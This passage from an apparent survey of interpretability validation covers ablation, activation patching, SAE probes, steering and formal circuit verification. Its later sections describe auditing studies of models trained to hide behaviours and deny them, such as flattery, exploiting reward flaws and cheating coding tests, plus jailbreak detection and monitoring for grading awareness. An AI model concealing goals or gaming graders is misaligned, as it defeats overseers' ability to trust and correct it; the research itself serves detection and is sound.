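One of the tested circuits describes how GPT-2 small identifies who receives an object in a sentence about two people. Its discoverers defined it as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole components. This differs from testing the connections, because ablating a component overwrites its output and so changes the input to every later component, whereas overwriting a connection changes the input to only one.

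The replacement value determines what information the ablation removes. Zeros are arbitrary and may put the network in a state that never occurs normally. Averages and values from other prompts keep the network closer to its usual state, but they remove only the information that varies between the chosen prompts. If every prompt has the same grammar, the ablated components can still supply it, so the circuit is never tested on grammar. Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task the circuit has to perform. A circuit's score therefore means little unless the researchers also report how they ablated the rest of the network.

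Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, is stricter. It treats every path from input to output as separate. Researchers hypothesize what information each path carries, then replace the activations on that path with ones from other inputs that share this information. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before. In the small network, the hypothesis that $h_2$ is irrelevant would allow any value of $h_2$, so the test would find the case in which $x$ is 0, $h_2$ is 1 and the output is wrong. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full test impractical. Miller and colleagues left it out of their experiments for this reason.

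### Patching along a direction

Networks often spread a feature over many neurons, so researchers also patch along a single direction in activation space. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the activation vector on the base input, $\mathbf{h}'$ the one on the source input and $\mathbf{v}$ a direction of length 1. The patch changes only how far the vector extends along $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{patched}} = \mathbf{h} + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}' - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{v}.$$

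Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the direction by training. It adjusts $\mathbf{v}$ until the patches have the effect that the researchers' algorithm predicts.

Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along a direction can have the predicted effect even if the network never uses that direction. In their example, an input $x$ gives the hidden units the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0. The direction $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ lies halfway between these two units. Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden units from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. But the patch produced this output by making the second unit nonzero, and it did not change the third unit,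 which normally carries the signal.

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence that first mentions Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary". The researchers used DAS to find directions that carry the order of the first two names, and patched between sentences that differ only in that order. A successful patch makes the model prefer "John". On average, GPT-2 small gives the right name odds of about 33 to 1. The table shows the percentage of this preference, measured in log-odds, that each patch removed. At 100 percent the two names are equally likely, and above 100 percent the preference is reversed.

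| Where they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in an MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, minus the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the MLP direction removed nearly half of the model's preference for the right answer on names and sentence templates that DAS had not seen. But patching the whole layer, which includes this direction, slightly increased that preference. If the layer normally carried the order of the names, patching all of it should also have reduced the preference, as it did in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

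Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that accurately describes the network may also have a part that cannot affect the output. They apply the test from the table's second row to the three-unit example. The third unit's direction carries the signal, yet it loses 80 percent of its effect when they remove the part that cannot affect the output, and the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5.

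This calculation depends on Wu and colleagues not restoring the direction's length to 1 after removing that part shortens it. If the length is restored, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction then also gives 5, because in a network with one output, only one direction affects it. The three-unit network therefore can't show whether the test is sound, although the test can still be informative in GPT-2, where an MLP layer has 768 outputs.

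Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 result. A direction that flips 4.2 percent of answers has an IIA of 4.2 percent, and they regard that as finding nothing. They point out that the log-odds measure can reach 50 percent when the probability of the right name falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, so one can matter without flipping the answer by itself.

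The two groups agree on the main measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got an IIA of about 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP layer, and concluded that the layer carries hardly any information about the order of the names. Researchers would therefore have had reason to doubt the MLP direction if they had either measured IIA or patched the whole layer.

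A second experiment, on factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, is less convincing. Makelov and colleagues found directions that make the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to return the answer from the source prompt and would probably not work for any other fact.

### Many explanations of one small network

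Redundancy can give even a small network thousands of rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then checked every possible circuit. They found 85 that gave the right answer on all the test data with the rest of the network deleted. On average, there were 535.8 ways to interpret a circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with its activations, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

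Interchange interventions didn't determine which of two XOR algorithms matched a network. Méloux and colleagues looked for places in the network where each algorithm could be located with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 ways altogether, even though the researchers counted only mappings that they couldn't extend to cover more activations.

These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. The circuit test doesn't require a minimal circuit, so a working circuit with a spare neuron counts as a separate circuit. Two explanations also count as different if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But the two XOR algorithms take different steps, and both pass.

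The problem got worse in larger networks. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

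No one has made a similar count for a language model, because there are far too many circuits to check. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why. They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Predicting or controlling a network likewise doesn't require a unique explanation, but finding out whether the network takes a particular step requires a test for which the rival explanations predict different results.

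### When the alignment map does the work

To test an algorithm against a network, researchers need an alignment map, a rule that translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. DAS allows only linear maps, which amount to rotating the activation space, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any map is allowed, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, under a few conditions. The most important are that no two inputs produce the same hidden state and that every layer has hidden states leading to each possible output.

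The proof works because a hidden state then identifies the input, so a complicated enough map can store the right response to every swap. For each combination of inputs, the map translates the swapped variables back into a hidden state from which the network happens to produce the answer the algorithm predicts. Such a map may be too complicated to learn from data, so Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks as maps.

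The first task has four inputs. The network must output whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. With the most complex maps tested, a network with random weights reached an IIA of over 80 percent for an algorithm that calculates the two equalities separately. Random guessing would give about 50 percent.

They then used the task with two names to test Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Before training, none of the models could do the task, but non-linear maps still reached almost 100 percent IIA on models of every size. The theorem does not cover these untrained models, because it assumes a network that solves the task. In the largest model, a map with eight layers scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. A perfect IIA therefore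 can't show that a network follows an algorithm if the map could have learned the task by itself.

Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that researchers don't have to allow arbitrary maps. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's performance during training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that no one has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some features need several dimensions. It also treats the choice of map as inseparable from deciding which interventions count as evidence that the network implements an algorithm.

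A second defence is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed, as one would expect if it had memorised its answers. They agree that this kind of generalisation should be central to the method.

Both defences help, but restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that the network stores information linearly. A high score then supports the algorithm and this assumption together, and a low score could mean that either is wrong. The assumption fails for small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, which store the sequences non-linearly. No exceptions are known in language models, but this is weak evidence if most researchers have searched with linear maps. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that they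 too can learn part of the task. Running the same search on a network with random weights shows how much of a score comes from the map.

### From the surrogate to the network

All these tests use a sample of inputs. Formal verification can cover every input in a range, but a proof about a surrogate supports no conclusion about the network until someone also proves how much the two can differ.

Suppose a network gives each input a score for some dangerous behaviour, and the score must stay below 0.5. Let $N(x)$ be the network's score and $S(x)$ the surrogate's. A solver, a program that searches for a counterexample or proves that there is none, shows that $S(x) \le 0.2$ for every input in the range. If a second proof shows that the two scores never differ by more than $\delta$ on the same range, then

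$$N(x) \le S(x) + |N(x) - S(x)| \le 0.2 + \delta .$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the network's score can't exceed 0.3, so it meets the requirement. With $\delta = 0.4$, the limit is 0.6, and the proof about the surrogate is no longer enough to show that the network meets the requirement.

A measured difference can't replace $\delta$. If the scores differed by less than 0.1 on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, we could be 95 percent confident that larger differences occur on less than about 0.03 percent of inputs of the same kind. The network's score might still exceed 0.5 on some of those inputs, and an attacker could look for them.

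*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves a minimum accuracy for the network itself. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves a limit on how much a circuit can differ from its network. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) rebuilds part of a network so that a solver can check it. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out axioms that an explanation should satisfy and checks them statistically.

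| Project | Object studied | Inputs covered | What is proved | What is only measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | The original network | All inputs of a small task | A minimum accuracy | The link between short proofs and understanding |
| Hadad and colleagues | A circuit and the original network | Small regions around chosen images | A limit on the difference in output | How often uncertified circuits exceed that limit |
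| Somani | A circuit in a rebuilt network | 1,280 prompts | Agreement with a symbolic rule, and three other properties | How well the rebuilt network predicts ordinary text |
| Palumbo and colleagues | An explanation and the original network | A random sample | Nothing about untested inputs | The error rate for each axiom |

### Compact proofs

The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every input. Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are $64^4$, or about 17 million, inputs, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64. A compact proof uses an explanation of how the network works to cover many inputs at once. Wherever the explanation is approximate, the proof has to allow for the worst possible error, so a poor explanation gives a weak guarantee.

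The proof already accounts for the explanation's errors, so no separate step from surrogate to network is needed. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave higher guaranteed accuracy. The main obstacle was that many small errors with no obvious pattern added up, because a proof must cover the worst case, in which they all point the same way. That problem is likely to be much worse in a large network.

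### Proving that a circuit stays close to its network

Hadad and colleagues give the solver a copy of the circuit and a copy of the whole network, connected to the same input. The solver searches for an input, within a small distance of a chosen image, on which the two outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. If no such input exists, the circuit is certified for that region. They remove components from the full network one by one and keep each removal only if the solver certifies the resulting circuit.

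For comparison, they ran the same procedure but checked each removal on sampled inputs. They then tested how many of the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance over the whole region.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Average time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 612 s |
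| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the certified circuits held, because the procedure accepts only circuits that do. More than half of the sampled circuits failed on some input close to the images on which they had been checked. The certified circuits needed only one to three more components on average. However, finding a sampled circuit took less than a second, and the networks were small ones from a competition for verification software. Current solvers can't handle the largest models.

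This guarantee still allows the wrong circuit in the two-unit network. With $h_2$ fixed at 0, a solver would prove that the circuit with only $h_1$ matches the network on every input. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, in which the activations outside the circuit may take any values they have on inputs in a given range. Only the circuit with both units meets it, because the one-unit circuit gives the wrong output when $x$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 1. When they tested circuits found by replacing activations with zeros or averages, between 33 and 63 percent met the second guarantee, depending on the images and the method.

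More than one circuit may agree exactly with a network on every input. Hadad and colleagues describe a network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ that combines six components by XOR ($\oplus$) and always outputs $x_2$. One component equals $x_2$, and two others equal $x_1$ and $x_1 \oplus x_2$, whose XOR is also $x_2$. Each of these two circuits matches the network perfectly with the other components removed, and removing any component from either circuit breaks the match. Proving that both circuits match gives no reason to think that the smaller one describes the network better, though one could still prefer it for its size.

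### Rebuilding the network so that a solver can check it

Somani started with a language model the size of GPT-2 small that had to predict whether a quotation should end with a single or a double quotation mark. Attempts to find a circuit and verify it directly had failed. Somani therefore removed the model's normalisation steps, which are hard for solvers to handle, and replaced some attention heads with short programs that use the tokens and their positions to select where to attend.

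The result was a circuit with three connections. On all 1,280 prompts, it gave the same answer as a simple symbolic rule, and irrelevant changes to the prompt did not affect its answer. Deleting any one connection changed the answer on 640 prompts. The answer also stayed the same under every change of up to 0.01 in each number of the final activation vector. A solver is most useful for this last property, because the property covers infinitely many possible changes. One could check the others by running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts.

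Somani states that the proofs apply to the rebuilt model, not the original, and cover only the choice between two quotation marks. They also treat the circuit in exact arithmetic, so separate tests have to confirm that the running software agrees with it. The solver found a counterexample outside the 1,280 prompts. For bracket matching, which requires the same kind of algorithm, the only circuit that gave exactly the right answers kept all 144 attention heads.

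An earlier experiment with a tiny model shows why matching outputs were not enough. After Somani installed the programs, further training restored the right behaviour, and in one run the outputs were almost identical to the original model's. But the model had learned to bypass the programs and no longer needed them. For the larger model, Somani froze all the weights outside the programs so that training could not create a new bypass.

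### Checking an explanation step by step

Palumbo and colleagues use statistics instead of solvers. Their method needs two translations, one from the network's activations to the explanation's symbols and one back. Under two of their axioms, the symbols that the explanation produces should match those decoded from the network, both when each step starts from the network's state and when the explanation runs by itself from the beginning. Under the other two, the network's output should stay the same when the explanation replaces one step of the network or all the steps up to a given point.

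Checking each step separately is not enough, because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 1 percent of inputs, the whole chain could be wrong on as many as 10 percent. Palumbo and colleagues also criticise IIA and causal scrubbing because both compare only outputs and do not directly check that the intermediate states agree.

They tried the axioms on a published explanation of a network that does modular addition, and on a small transformer they trained to decide whether a logical formula can be true. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the transformer was right on 99.76 percent of test cases. According to their explanation, its first layer reads the clauses and its second tries out assignments of true and false to the variables. A small network can do this because five variables have at most 32 assignments.

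For each axiom, Palumbo and colleagues report the share of test inputs that violate it, with a confidence interval. This takes little computation and no solver, but it estimates only the average violation rate on inputs like those tested, so it can miss rare failures. The method also requires an explanation of every step of the network, which researchers have found mainly for small models trained on a single task. Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms necessary but accept that they may not be sufficient.

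## Is the surrogate good enough for a given use?

Whether a surrogate is good enough depends on the use. For four common uses, the table lists what the surrogate must get right, over which inputs, how much error is tolerable, and the simplest alternative method.

| Use | What must be right | Over which inputs | Tolerable error | Simplest rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | At least one suggestion | Examples of the puzzling behaviour | Large, if someone tests the suggestions | Asking a language model to guess |
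| Detecting a property | Whether each input has it | Everything the detector will see, including new attacks | Depends on the cost of misses and false alarms | A linear classifier on the activations |
| Steering behaviour | The effect on the output, including side effects | All prompts on which the change is active | Depends on how much damage to other abilities is acceptable | An instruction in the prompt |
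| Supporting a safety claim | Whether a dangerous mechanism is present | Every situation the claim covers, however rare | Very small | Tests of behaviour |

Validation does not strictly require comparing the surrogate with another method. An SAE may detect harmful requests well enough for a monitor even if a simpler classifier does it better, and beating the classifier would not prove that the SAE's latents match the network's features. But the other method's score shows how hard the task is. If a surrogate and a person who only reads the prompt are both right 90 percent of the time, the surrogate adds nothing to what the prompt already reveals.

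### Suggesting hypotheses

A surrogate used only to suggest hypotheses can be useful even if it is often wrong, because someone tests each suggestion before relying on it. Researchers study this use with auditing games, in which one group trains a network to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, describe a 2025 game in which three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. The number of successful teams doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, and researchers can't repeat the game with people who already know the answer.

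Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours and not to confess to them. The versions covered 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent could always chat with the model and sometimes had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

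With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The most helpful tool raised the success rate to 58.0 percent by making the model continue many different raw texts without the usual chat format. This tool did not use the network's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model.

SAEs helped in one case, where the agent detected a model's scepticism of AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 of 16 when it also saw the SAE's most active latents. If SAEs made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large in their favour in just under 1 percent of such comparisons, so one case among 56 models is weak evidence by itself. However, the latents concerned AI governance and criticism of regulation, and they led the agent to ask about AI policy. Having the same model continue raw texts worked in 15 of 16 runs.

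In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving them. The SAE gave the agent a good clue, latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding. The success rate therefore depends on the user as well as the tool, and a more capable investigator might get more out of the same latents.

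The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents describing it and had received only the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On these models, the five tools that use the network's internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. The tools made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and they made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confessing.

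*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports a more favourable result. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle beat all the other interpretability methods in the comparison at uncovering what secret-keeping models hide.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) points out that narrow training often leaves concepts in the activations that appear nowhere in the prompt. If a model has been trained to hide a word, an auditor can look for an active concept that is absent from the conversation. Most natural behaviours are caused by something in the prompt, so the auditor has no such concept to look for.

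Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of natural behaviours and found their causes by editing prompts. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a function whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It made this mistake in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

They then gave an AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. In some runs the agent could also consult an SAE's labelled latents, an activation oracle, or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen edit that had this effect gets a higher score than a randomly chosen edit that didn't. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

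None of the three tools helped the agent answer the 1,294 questions about Gemma. Across various limits on how much the agent could look up, the tools changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. Results were similar with agents from two other companies. The tools' output usually described both the concept that the edit would remove and the behaviour, but hardly ever included a claim that one caused the other. The natural-language autoencoder's output contained an explicit causal claim for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered.

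Karvonen and colleagues let the agent read activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result it had to predict. Their finding is therefore not evidence against interventions such as activation patching.

Defenders of surrogates often recommend them for finding hypotheses, which is a different use from judging a hypothesis that someone else has proposed. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had led researchers to the cause of a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, left out the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60 percent of the time. There were only four cases, and people who knew the answers wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier.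 Still, a surrogate saves little work if it suggests a cause that a language model would have suggested without it. Karvonen and colleagues accept that the tools may be useful for a different task, scanning thousands of conversations for something odd.

### Detecting a property

For detection, the simplest alternative to a surrogate is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector with weights learned from labelled examples. An SAE probe uses a few SAE latents instead of the activation vector. Researchers hoped that SAE probes would do better when training data was scarce or misleading, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

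In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether making SAE probes available alongside five ordinary methods improved performance on 113 classification tasks, using activations from Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, then measured its performance on separate test data.

With plenty of training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful average improvement when training used as few as two examples, when one class was rare, or when some examples were mislabeled. On eight tasks where the test inputs differed in kind from the training inputs, such as being in another language, SAE probes often did worse than an ordinary probe.

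Some of these failures came from irrelevant latents. A probe for the phrase "living room" used eight latents, one of which responded to objects in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on the changed inputs by 0.024. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a stronger rival method.

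In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how to detect whether a user intends harm. Their training data contained harmful and harmless requests, some with jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to get past a model's refusals. They tested the probes on other collections of requests and on jailbreaks absent from the training data. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as one that quotes a dangerous request but only asks for synonyms of its key words.

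A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of data and 0.999 on the new data. A single SAE latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fit the training data and worked on similar data, but they were distinctly worse on the new data, where the researchers had expected them to have an advantage.

The team suspected that the SAEs trailed the linear probe because their training data included no replies written by the chat model. Further training on real chats closed about half of the gap, and training new SAEs entirely on chats did no better. In the three-way split of risk, that half was objective error, because the original training data did not match the inputs that mattered.

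Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. For the original SAEs, this lowered AUROC by only about 0.002 on familiar kinds of data but by 0.048 on the new data. The SAEs had discarded information that was nearly irrelevant on familiar inputs but mattered on unfamiliar ones, so a reconstruction test on familiar inputs would not have revealed the problem.

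These results show that current SAEs are the wrong tool for this task, but not why. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts in the network, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no single latent for it. The team gave SAE research a lower priority after this project and similar results elsewhere, but kept SAEs as one of its tools.

SAEs did help the team find flaws in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which worked because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe as well. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws without an SAE by looking at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe.

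A detector can also fail because a latent has the wrong label. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 concepts from the labels of public SAE latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to detect it. These latents had an average AUROC of only 0.695. Using labelled examples to choose the best latent for each concept raised the average to 0.917. Counting the words in the text, without using the network, scored 0.914, and the best linear method scored 0.942.

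### When the property is rare

Even an AUROC of 0.999 may not be enough if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful. With that AUROC, a harmful request scores higher than 99.9 percent of the harmless ones on average, but about 1,000 harmless requests still score higher than it does. The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
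|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests ranked above each of 99 harmful ones | 1,000 | 0 |
| Harmless requests ranked above the last harmful one | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| AUROC | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Requests to read, from the top, to find 99 harmful ones | about 1,100 | 99 |
| Requests to read to find all 100 | 1,100 | about 100,100 |

Whether detector B is far better or far worse depends on whether the user can tolerate one miss in a hundred. The missed request might be the first example of a new kind of attack, and attackers who discover the gap will send more like it. The miss rate measured on past requests would then no longer apply.

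Accuracy on a test set that is half harmful and half harmless is also misleading when harmful requests are rare in use. A detector that catches 99 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones is 99 percent accurate on that test set. In a million requests of which 100 are harmful, it would flag 99 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be correct.

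Wu and colleagues checked part of this by adding 3,600 negative examples for each concept, so that only about 1 percent of examples were positive. The methods ranked in nearly the same order, and SAEs still did poorly. Sparse latents therefore had no advantage for rare concepts, at least at that frequency.

### Steering behaviour

Steering means changing activations to influence what the network writes. For example, researchers can set an SAE latent for baseball to a high value, which adds the latent's decoder direction to the activation and should make the network mention baseball. Setting it too high makes the text incoherent, so a fair test must also measure side effects.

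Wu and colleagues had a language model rate each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept ($c$), followed the user's instruction ($r$) and read as fluent English ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings gives a score of 0. The averages below cover two layers from each model, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

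| Method | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 0.615 |
| Direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching public label | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 |

Choosing latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. As with the shuffled decoder in Chanin's audit, evidence for one use did not apply to the other.

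Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly revise this result. They matched latents for Gemma-2-9B to tags, such as "baseball", that users put on posts in Stack Exchange forums. They then removed latents with little direct effect on the output and kept the best 50 or so matches. For several forums, these latents steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, although prompting was still better. Skipping the filter for output effects made only a modest difference, so a good match with a tag was mostly enough to find latents that could steer.

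The comparison with LoRA is somewhat biased toward the SAEs. The LoRA score comes from the AxBench concepts, while the SAEs were scored on forum tags, which are simpler. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on the AxBench concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen started from the latents that matched best, so their result shows that some latents steer well. Someone who needs a particular concept may still find no suitable latent for it. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research, where it can causally test whether a latent's label is right.

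### Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons

An auditor without access to a company's network may study an open one as a surrogate and hope that the conclusions carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families.

The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, the researchers recorded the log-odds, $\ln(p_{\text{yes}}/p_{\text{no}})$, then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change. These changes show which sentences a model relied on. For example, if a passage states the answer twice, one model may rely on the first statement and another on the second. Both answer "yes" with equal confidence, but deleting the first statement changes the log-odds of only one model.

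Agreement between two models is the squared correlation $r^2$, which is 1 if one model's values are an exact linear function of the other's. The median over all pairs was 0.718 for the answers, 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences, and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. The models' attention patterns agreed more closely, at 0.904 among the open models, but gave almost no information about which sentences mattered.

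Part of the gap between answers and reasons comes from pooling questions whose right answer is yes with those whose right answer is no. If two models both give positive log-odds on the first group and negative on the second, their $r^2$ will be high even if their confidence is otherwise unrelated. When Chlenski and colleagues analyzed the two groups separately, most of the gap disappeared.

| Questions | Agreement on answers | Agreement on effects of deletions |
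|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Right answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Right answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |

So we can't conclude that models generally agree more on answers than on reasons. But their agreement on reasons is far below what the measurement allows, since repeated measurements gave an $r^2$ of at least 0.913.

The average also includes prompts where the surrogate works well. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence in the passage mattered most to GPT-4o. It was right 82 percent of the time on the third of prompts where one sentence gave the strongest support for the answer, compared with 29 percent for guessing and 63 percent for picking a sentence by word overlap. On the other prompts, it was right 47 percent of the time. Qwen's confidence in its own answer didn't help identify the prompts where it was reliable.

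A surrogate for a network can also fall short when someone uses it to draw conclusions about the world. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate explained 92 percent of the variance in the network's predictions but only 67 percent of the variance in the real costs, compared with 87 percent for the network and 78 percent for a linear model fitted directly to the costs.

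The two errors can add up. If the variance of the real costs is set to 1, the network's typical error is $\sqrt{0.13} = 0.36$. If the network's predictions vary about as much as the costs do, the typical difference between surrogate and network is $\sqrt{0.08} = 0.28$. In the worst case, the surrogate's error on the real costs is the sum, 0.64, and it would explain only $1 - 0.64^2$, or 59 percent, of their variance. The surrogate may still describe the network well, but it would be a mistake to read it as a description of what drives insurance costs.

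Eshbaugh also trained a network to predict house prices in middle-income California districts. A linear surrogate explained roughly 65 percent of the variance in the network's predictions, both in those districts and in the richest ones. But the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93 in the richest districts, where the surrogate predicted prices slightly better than the network did. Measuring how well the surrogate matched the network therefore would not have revealed that the network had become unreliable.

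### Supporting a safety claim

Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview covers large-scale monitoring of activations during training and an analysis of the internal representations behind destructive actions. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card's methods, Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer of a late-training snapshot, about two thirds of the way through the network, and used gradients to find latents that influenced the output. The labels for these latents included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". For this use, the labels have to be right on the rare occasions when the model misbehaves, and the SAE has to fit the released model as well as it fits the snapshot.

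The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 uses internal readings to estimate how often training episodes showed awareness of being graded. According to Digital Applied (2026), the card gives a figure of about 24 percent for coding environments with a high risk of cheating the grader. This figure depends on the readings because the model almost never mentioned being graded in its text. The card also reports behavioural tests, in which Anthropic found Mythos 5 roughly comparable to its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

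A figure like 24 percent is hard to interpret without the error rates of the method. If a method detects a share $t$ of real cases and wrongly flags a share $u$ of the others, and the true frequency is $p$, then the share of episodes it flags is

$$s = t\,p + u\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{s-u}{t-u}.$$

Suppose the method detects 80 percent of real cases and flags 24 percent of everything it examines. The true frequency is 20 percent if the method wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest, but less than 7 percent if it wrongly flags 20 percent.

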